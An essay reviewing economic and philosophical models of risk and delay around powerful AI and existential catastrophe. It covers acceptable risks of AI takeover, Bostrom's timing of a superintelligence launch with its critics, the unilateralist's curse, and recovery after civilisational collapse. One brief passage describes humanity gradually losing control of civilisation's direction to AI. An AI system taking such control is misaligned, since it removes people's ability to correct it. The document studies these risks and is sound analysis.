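Raising θ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the acceptable risk from almost one in two to less than one in 300, because welfare then has an upper limit and faster growth adds little to welfare.

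Patience matters too, but its effect depends on when the danger comes. If θ is 1 and growth is 30%, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34% to 69%, because the planner cares more about the rich future that might follow. But if extinction were certain to come later, the same change would raise the minimum time she would accept before it from 30 years to 85.

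The low figures also depend on how well off people are today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and setting today's level at about 47,000 times that minimum reproduces their results. At that level, if θ is 1.5, people already enjoy more than 99% of the highest possible welfare and have almost nothing to gain from growth. If today's consumption were only 50 times the minimum, the acceptable risk in their preferred case would rise from 0.28% to about 9%.

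The case for spending on safety depends less on a high θ. When θ is 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk, but she would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

Growiec and Prettner's comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. They compare risky AI now with no takeover ever, so a risk below the limit shows only that building the AI is better than never building it. In their preferred case, a risk of 0.2% would be below the limit, but if ten years of research could halve that risk, waiting would be better still. Nick Bostrom's timing model includes the length of the wait as part of the choice.

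### Piloting before committing

A small trial may teach adopters some of what they would learn from full use, with less exposure to harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. If it deploys now, it earns immediately but can't recover the cost of deployment, and its system may capture only part of later improvements in AI. Waiting avoids that risk but teaches the company nothing about using AI in its own business. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the company learns how to use AI and can still decide against full deployment.

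In one of Tewari's illustrations, the company expects AI to become 80% more capable, but a system installed today would capture only a fifth of the improvement. Deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014 and a pilot is worth 0.117. The pilot costs 0.12 and builds skills worth about 0.22. If the pilot cost more than the skills are worth, the company should wait. If the installed system could capture four fifths of the improvement, full deployment would be worth 0.358 and the company should deploy now.

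Faster progress can be a reason to delay full deployment in both Tewari's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's. Tewari's company delays because today's system will soon be out of date, while the reason for delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that a better technology could do more damage.

The model's numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The model also covers only the company's own profits. Its pilot builds skill but doesn't test whether AI harms anyone else, so the model supports cautious regulation only if a small trial can also reveal large social harms.

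A small trial would be much more valuable if it were more likely to reveal harm. In Gans's model, a trial covering 5% of full use has only a 5% chance of revealing a harm. If careful monitoring raised that chance to 50%, the trial would be worth about 0.27 to the planner who put the chance of harm at 28% and could not reverse her decision. That is roughly eight times the value of her best choice without the monitoring.

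Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply this approach to society as a whole. In their model, taxes fail to produce the best outcome for society because the regulator can't observe how risky developers believe their own systems to be. The regulator can achieve it by first choosing between immediate release and a restricted trial, then using the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system.

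A pilot has to stay small to be useful, and a self-sustaining gene drive is designed to spread. The pilot also has to resemble full use, but a small trial cannot reproduce harms that appear only after millions of people have changed their behaviour. Finally, somebody has to be willing to stop it. Tewari advises companies to decide in advance which results would lead them to deploy the system and which would lead them to abandon it.

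The models give different advice largely because they start from different assumptions:

| Model | How people learn | Whether they can go back | Size of the harm | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting, however few people use the technology | Some sectors can't | Usually larger than the technology's output, and growing with it | Adopt gradually, starting with the safest sectors |
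| Gans | By using the technology | Considers both cases | Larger than the benefit, but survivable | Adopt early if it is reversible and the chance of harm isn't too high; if it is irreversible, start with partial use or none, unless harm is very unlikely |
| Growiec and Prettner | They don't | No | Human extinction | Build the AI only if the risk is below a limit, which depends heavily on risk aversion, and spend far more on safety |
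| Tewari | Through a pilot that builds the company's own skills | Yes after a pilot, but the cost of full deployment is sunk | The company's own losses only | Run a pilot if the skills are worth more than it costs, unless immediate deployment is worth more |

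## What does waiting cost, and does the option survive the wait?

The economic models of adoption measure the losses from delay mainly in output. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures them in years of life. He asks when people should launch superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, if only the interests of those now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure most of what kills them, including ageing, but one that didn't might kill everyone.

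He compares the choice to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation, but the disease will kill her without it. If she waits for a better surgeon, she may die before one arrives.

### The simplest calculation

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly the worldwide life expectancy at birth (73 years) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

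If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, a planner who could gain only wealth would accept a risk of less than 1%.

The 97% depends on a cure for ageing that reaches everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

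### Choosing a date

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. His formula for the best date is equivalent to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during the wait and lose their chance of a long life. The wait is eight months if the risk is 20% today, and more than nine years if it is 50%.

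Very fast and very slow research both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 1.7 years if research cuts the risk by 90% a year, because the work is soon done. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because too many people would die while waiting for it to fall much.

Bostrom makes the model more realistic in stages:

| What the model counts | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
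|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Also discounts the future at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also makes life twice as good after the launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Also gives each extra year of life less value than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting usually delays the launch because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry. If life would be much better, discounting also favours an earlier date, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. The last row reflects the caution that would lead most people to refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

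The constant death rate makes short waits look more harmful than they are. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths annually worldwide. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or less than 0.8% of the population, because most people are young enough to have decades left. Using the actual death rate in the first row's model lowers the acceptable risk from about 19% to between 6% and 7%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. So even someone who cares only about people now alive has more reason to wait than Bostrom's table suggests.

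### Fast development, then a short pause

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of rapid progress, followed by slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

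In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away. After it arrives, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the following five. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore nearly halve the risk, while one more year would cut it by only another 5%. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk is 50% today, and about nine months if it is 20%.

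If people could also speed up development and the risk were 20%, they should build the system as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The length of the pause depends largely on his assumptions. Many of his results are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. The models give a good reason to pause while research is most productive, but they are not evidence that this period will last about a year.

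Bostrom also considers developers who run safety tests during the pause and use the results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In the scenario with a system five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results allow an earlier launch. Bostrom notes that this value of learning before an irreversible decision depends on whether the people in charge let the results change their plans.

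Better medicine would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion more than most of the factors he models in detail.

The value of a pause depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% and to delay development by no more than a year. In the scenario, which is based on forecasters' judgements, 18 months of development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe.

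Without safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17.2 months even with all of the laboratory's computing power. Development may last at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the danger limit and the deadline.

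Gan also distinguishes between the danger of each month that a powerful model is in use and the danger of each step to a stronger model. A pause prevents new steps, but existing models remain dangerous while it lasts.

### Would it be worth killing 97% of people?

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Out of every 100 people, the three survivors would live a total of 4,200 years, compared with 4,000 if all 100 lived for another 40.

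The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is worse than this massacre for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, while a failed launch would leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when life expectancy rises, but not which risks are "acceptable". It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and how the value of each extra year falls. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same.

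These replies make the 97% figure much less important, but they don't fully answer the objection. Even when Bostrom gives extra years of life less value, the best launch date can come while the risk of killing everyone is still above 20%. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die also helps only a little, because developers who launch a superintelligence are doing more than allowing deaths.

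The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also thinks the model misrepresents people alive now. He doubts that most of them would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds no mention of consent in Bostrom's paper.

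Häggström also fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally. He had the same worry in 2016 about Bostrom's earlier argument that tiny reductions in the risk of extinction have enormous value.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms from readers on LessWrong. He considers the interests of existing people only one part of a more complicated morality, but worth analysing separately. When a reader objected that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants, he replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. He accepted that many people want humanity to survive, but said this belonged in a separate analysis he had set aside.

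Studying one moral consideration at a time is reasonable, but "swift to harbor, slow to berth" reads as practical advice, even though Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The surgery comparison also obscures the problem of consent, since a patient who agrees to an operation risks only her own life.

### When future generations count

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or ten million years of delay.

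The 2003 and 2026 papers are compatible because they consider different risks of waiting. People alive today mainly risk dying before the launch, while humanity as a whole mainly risks another disaster destroying civilisation first, which is much less likely in any given year. Binder's 2021 post *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs the danger of another disaster against the progress of safety research. It concludes that accepting a risk of a few per cent from deployment could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept a higher one.

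Bostrom's formula gives a much longer wait if we replace the death rate of 2.5% with an invented extinction risk of 0.1% a year and ignore any danger after a successful launch. If research cuts the risk from launching by a tenth each year, people should wait until that risk is just under 1%, instead of 18.6%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years instead of eight months.

Even a modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. Another LessWrong reader calculated the effect of people giving up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months. Their expected lifespan would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. If people gave up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least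 28 years in every case the reader tested.

### Can we still do it later?

Michael Aird (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, thinks that waiting often only partly preserves the choice, although people who argue for waiting often say the choice will still be there afterwards. Each year of delay usually loses some of the benefit, and sometimes the opportunity disappears altogether. The only good reasons to delay are that we might learn more or that the action itself will become more beneficial.

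Aird adds that some steps are easier to reverse than they look. If campaigners draw politicians' attention to an issue and later regret it, they can stop campaigning and the politicians may lose interest. The issue might also have become prominent anyway, in which case the campaign only made that happen sooner. A developer could use the same reasoning to excuse a dangerous launch, by arguing that a competitor would soon have launched a similar system. But a year's delay can matter a great deal if safety research during that year would make the later launch less dangerous.

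Roughly 62 million people die each year, and those who die during the wait lose the option of a longer life. Younger people and later generations may still have it, but a later AI launch could be more dangerous than the one postponed. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly once the pause ended.

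A pause could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Even if nobody was inconsistent, a pause could keep being extended if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, because each new group might have its own reasons to wait for decades. A rule to launch once the risk fell to a fixed level would guard against this if later leaders kept to it.

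### One actor is enough

A developer that waits keeps its own option open, but it can't stop others from acting. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and one of them, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such mistakes are likely even when everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take a step that would affect everybody, and each judges independently whether it would do good. The most optimistic person decides for the whole group. If p is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful step to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

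1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In one of their examples, the step is bad enough that a single person would mistakenly take it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. Irreversibility makes the problem worse because the others can't undo the mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their evidence, or act only if the step looks much better than neutral. In one version of their model with four people, each should act only if she expects a benefit at least as large as the typical error in her own estimate.

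The formula assumes that people err independently. AI developers read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap, which would weaken the curse. But the model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, and commercial or military rivalry gives developers further reasons to launch.

The same problem can work in the other direction. A rule of unanimous consent would protect against a reckless launch, but it would also let the most pessimistic member block a beneficial one.

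### A small chance every year

In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel warn that the unilateralist's curse and low reversibility compound each other. Their point about recurring chances also applies to a long wait. If the chance that somebody launches is 1% each year, it rises to about 10% over ten years and 95% over 300.

This is a much stronger objection to waiting for centuries than to the short pauses that Bostrom favours. But even a short pause is fragile if several developers could break it. If four developers each have an independent 5% chance of launching in any year, the chance that at least one launches during a three-year pause is about 46%.

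The yearly chance of a launch could also fall. If it started at 1% and halved every 50 years, the total chance would never rise much above half. A long delay therefore helps only if it keeps making a launch less likely, or makes it safer before it happens.

People can lift a ban but may be unable to take back a launch. If a ban has the same small chance of ending every year, it will almost certainly end eventually. Bostrom worries most about a permanent ban if every country enforces it strictly, because development could not continue anywhere else. But even a ban that ends after 80 years is effectively permanent for someone with 40 years left to live.

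## What makes a catastrophe irrecoverable?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe by whether a drastic loss is permanent, not by how many people die. Even a disaster that set civilisation back by several centuries might be temporary on the timescale of humanity. A plague that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors' descendants rebuilt what had been lost. A permanent tyranny that made life miserable could qualify even if it killed no one.

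In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He treats it as a form of lock-in and distinguishes three kinds: extinction, which leaves a world without people; irrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation never returns; and lasting dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord doesn't think that only humans count, and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that the definition leaves room for the value of other animals and of any successors to *Homo sapiens*.

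*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an outcome close to Ord's dystopia, in which people permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. This could happen gradually, as people hand more and more decisions to AI, and they might stay prosperous throughout. The loss becomes existential only when they have no realistic way to take those decisions back.

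Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, since a recovery might always come later. Suppose a war cut the chance of a flourishing future from 80% to 1%. Humanity would have kept its potential in the sense that flourishing would still be possible, but its future would have lost almost all of its expected value. Greaves discusses definitions based on potential and on expected value in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Expected value is more useful for choosing a policy, because a tiny remaining chance of recovery would be little comfort.

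Bostrom derives from his definition a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule would rank a policy that cut the risk of such a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point above one that saved a million lives but left the risk unchanged. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against focusing on this one probability.

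### Peace, a war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population of about 8 billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If the survivors recovered, nearly all of human history could still lie ahead.

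Some people reject this conclusion because they think people who are never born lose nothing. On that view, extinction is worse than the 99% war mainly because it kills another 80 million people, which adds only about 1% to the toll. Parfit's partial answer was that people who don't care how many future lives there are may still care about science, the arts and progress towards a just society, all of which extinction would end. Others reject the conclusion because they expect the future to contain more misery than happiness, which would make a longer history worse.

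The post *Irrecoverable collapse* questions a factual assumption, that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. It defines an irrecoverable collapse as one after which population, science, technology and industry never return to their earlier levels. Let q be the chance that the 99% war leads to such a collapse. Suppose the future is worth F if civilisation recovers and nothing if it doesn't. Leaving aside the immediate deaths:

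loss from the 99% war = qF

further loss from extinction = (1 − q)F

If q is 10%, the further loss is nine times as large, as Parfit's argument requires. If q is above 50%, the 99% war causes most of the loss. Even if q is 10%, preventing the 99% war would save 7.92 billion lives and a tenth of the future.

### Would enough people survive?

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. By collapse she meant that nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, had stopped working for more than six months. She considered three cases:

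| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez expects survivors to live at first on stored food and leftover supplies, which would give them time to learn to farm, fish or hunt. People don't always learn in time. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 trained and well-supplied explorers, slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers. In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects more than 50 million people to have the skills and resources to live without modern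 infrastructure.

Rodriguez estimates that repopulating the Earth would take only 100 to 1,000 people. The survivors would also be scattered, so one drought or epidemic would be unlikely to kill them all. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to die out.

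Rodriguez acknowledges that these figures are too low if the groups' fates are linked. Adding a 1% chance of a disaster that wiped out all 800 groups would raise the risk of extinction to just over 1%, about 30 times the original figure. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are rough judgements, and she calls her work a first step, but they suggest that the 99% war would probably leave enough people to continue the species.

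### How long might recovery take?

The Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022), in *Pandemics and Cities*, studied 165 cities with known death rates and found that, on average, they regained their earlier populations within two centuries. Cities on coasts and rivers and cities in trade networks such as the Hanseatic League grew fastest.

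The plague left buildings and equipment intact, so survivors had much less to rebuild than they would after a nuclear war. Jedwab and colleagues found that cities recovered more slowly when their whole region had suffered badly than when they had suffered alone. After a worldwide collapse, no unharmed region would be left to send migrants or goods.

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions as a rough measure of population and identified 154 downturns over 30,000 years. The median downturn lasted 98 years. Populations that had suffered downturns more often tended to lose less in each one and recover better. But 86% of the downturns ended with the population measure still below its starting level, and a new downturn often began before it had fully recovered.

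Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that people reduced to hunting and gathering would need about 5,000 years to rebuild an industrial economy, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn allows 2,000 years to establish farming, roughly as long as it took in the Near East, and another 2,500 to develop a complex pre-industrial society, the typical time in a study of 23 regional histories. The remaining 500 years are for industrialisation, based on how the share of workers in farming has fallen since about 1500.

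The first step is the weakest. Jehn bases it partly on how long Riris and colleagues' population downturns lasted, which is a poor measure of how long people need to develop farming. Jehn also misreports the data by saying that most downturns took 100 to 500 years to recover from. Only 31% lasted that long, and nearly as many lasted 50 years or less. The whole estimate assumes favourable conditions, so it gives how long a recovery might take if it happened, not how likely it is.

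A recovery after 5,000 years would come too late for about 200 generations, but it could still restore most of humanity's long-term prospects. The wait would add some danger. A hypothetical 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction from natural disasters each year would add up to about 5% over the whole period.

A rebuilt civilisation could also collapse again. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Their model civilisation collapses when it runs out of resources or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. In one scenario it starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After each collapse it lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. It is therefore active for 384 of the 1,000 years.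 If it restarted with 300 units each time, it would be active for 600.

Across the scenarios, the rate of resource use and the fraction restored after a collapse had the largest effects. But Blanco and colleagues chose these values rather than measuring them. They also assumed recovery by restoring some resources after every collapse, so their model can't test whether a collapse would be permanent.

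### What survivors would have to work with

Jehn doubts that survivors could industrialise again. Industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and people have since used up much of the easily mined coal and metal. Coal is the larger problem, because survivors could reuse metal from the ruins but not coal that has already been burned. Charcoal and water power could replace some of it, though perhaps not enough for an industrial revolution. The accessible coal that remains therefore has an option value that energy prices leave out, since a later civilisation might need it to industrialise again. Environmental damage could be a harder limit. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gives the example of a disaster that destroys civilisation and ruins the environment, making recovery impossible.

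Survivors would at least know that an industrial society is possible. Jehn notes that Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did, but nobody had thought of it. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed. After a global collapse, survivors would have no industrial country to learn from, though books and abandoned machines could give them some of the same help. But ruins alone may not be enough. European builders largely lost the Roman method of making concrete for centuries, even though the Pantheon was still standing.

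Industry might also return without good institutions. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who expects that a culture emerging from catastrophe would be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded. MacAskill also thinks today's level of democracy is higher than we should expect if history ran again. OscarD is less pessimistic, because the places that would probably suffer least in a nuclear winter (Australia, New Zealand and southern South America) are unusually democratic, and because communities that cooperate might survive better than those that fight. OscarD also used an AI model to review 74 past civilisations. Democracy appeared to have arisen independently about four times, but OscarD treats this as weak evidence.

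A temporary decline in values could have permanent effects. In a comment on OscarD's post, Denkenberger points out that if people built advanced AI during the decline, their worse values might shape its goals and become locked in. Civilisation would then have recovered its technology but ended in a lasting dystopia.

In a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Haydn Belfield summarises his 2023 book chapter on the subject and says he considers both extinction after a collapse and irrecoverable collapse unlikely. The case against extinction is stronger, because people have fed themselves without modern technology for most of their history. Nobody has seen an industrial society rebuild itself from nothing, so confidence that survivors would eventually recover relies much more on guesswork.

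### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Riris and colleagues' results suggest that societies can adapt through disasters they survive. Engineers do something similar when they test a rocket, find out why it exploded and change the design. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because the first error would leave nobody able to correct it. A lasting dystopia would also prevent correction if nobody living in it had the power to try anything else.

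American physicists risked both recoverable and irrecoverable errors when they developed nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, they calculated that the bomb would release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The fallout made islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, but the physicists could still correct their mistake, which nobody could have done if the first test had ignited the atmosphere.

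An insurer can estimate the danger of house fires from thousands of past fires, but nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction this way because nobody would survive to record one. People can still learn from theory, near misses and tests of weaker versions of a technology. But they have to assume that a full-scale failure would resemble the smaller ones, and this is hardest to know when the technology is new. A good safety record is also limited evidence, because if a technology carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would still have a 61% chance of surviving its first 50 years.

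### When the danger continues

High estimates of existential risk are common. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that higher risk can make reducing it less valuable if the danger continues, although it might seem to do the opposite.

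Suppose each century of human existence is worth v and has the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the world is then

V = v(1 − r) / r

This is worth four centuries if r is 20%, and almost 1,000 if r is 0.1%. Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f but leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v / r, which includes this century and the expected value of those that follow. The gain is therefore

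f × r × (v / r) = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The larger cut is ten times as likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long on average.

The higher we think the risk is, the less a cut of a given number of percentage points is worth. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while reducing it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century. The gap grows if later centuries are more valuable. If the value of a century grew with the square of its distance from today, cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth 4.5 times as much as the present century at a risk of 20%, and almost 50,000 times as much at a risk of 0.2%.

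Thorstad thinks the most promising way to avoid this result is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the safe future after it is worth S, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The second term is the greater chance of reaching safety. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but only about 0.4 of a century if it lasts 20 centuries. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is probably false.

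Extinction still matters under Thorstad's argument, because half a century of everyone's lives is an enormous benefit. He disputes the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, fighting poverty. Lasting protection would be worth more than a single reduction. Cutting a 20% risk by 90% in every century would be worth 45 centuries.

Parfit's comparison also becomes less dramatic. At a risk of 20% a century, the survivors of the 99% war could expect about four more centuries instead of a billion years. If ten billion people were born in each century, extinction would prevent 40 billion lives, about five times as many as the 99% war would end. A slow recovery from 80 million people would reduce the difference further.

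## Is the chance to decide later a good reason to prevent human extinction?

Thorstad's formulas assume that a century of human existence has positive value. If future centuries held more misery than happiness, preventing extinction would make things worse. A common response is that we don't need to know yet whether the future will be good, because people who survive can find out later and decide whether humanity should carry on.

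Bostrom gave a version of this response in his 2013 paper on existential risk. He thought our present ideas about what is valuable might be badly confused. Suppose a completely reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that seemed wonderful at the time but was in fact dismal. Bostrom therefore saw great option value in keeping, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

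Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, breaks the argument into premises. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. We are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If we are, there is great option value in keeping our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer the future accordingly.
3. Preventing extinction preserves that ability.
4. Therefore, preventing extinction has great option value.

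MacAskill argued in 2014 that people who survive can still let humanity die out later or, more realistically, reduce their numbers. After extinction, nobody would be left to reverse it. Another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth is still habitable, but nobody could choose to make that happen.

In this argument, survival keeps the choice open, as waiting does in the gene-drive example. But the ministry in that example makes the later decision itself, and after a year it still wants to end malaria. People who prevent extinction leave the decision to successors who may want something else.

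### What the option is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction is worth 0, a good future 100 and a bad future −100. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that our successors will be careful, meaning that they would recognise a bad future and stop it, which also gives 0, and a 30% chance that they will be careless and would not stop a bad future.

| Successors | Chance | Odds of a good future | Odds of a bad future | Value without the option | Value with the option |
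|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 80% | 20% | 60 | 80 |
| Careless | 30% | 40% | 60% | −20 | −20 |
| Average | | | | 36 | 50 |

The option adds 14 to the expected value of survival, because there is a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that careful successors will face a bad future and avoid a loss of 100 by stopping it. There is also an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) of a bad future under careless successors, which lowers the expected value by 18 even with the option. If all successors would stop a bad future, survival would be worth 68.

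In this example, survival is worth 36 even without the option to decide later, so the option only strengthens an already sufficient case for preventing extinction. It can change the decision only when survival would otherwise look worse than extinction.

### Who would have to use it?

Gloor (2021), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, calls this reason for preventing extinction the "naive argument from option value". He objects that it relies on later generations to prevent bad futures in "precisely the one instance where it is least needed". If thoughtful altruists control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases where something goes wrong unexpectedly and compassionate people never get control.

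Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) make the same objection in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, although they favour preventing extinction for other reasons. A forum essay, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023), asks why a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants were able and willing to reflect and then stop.

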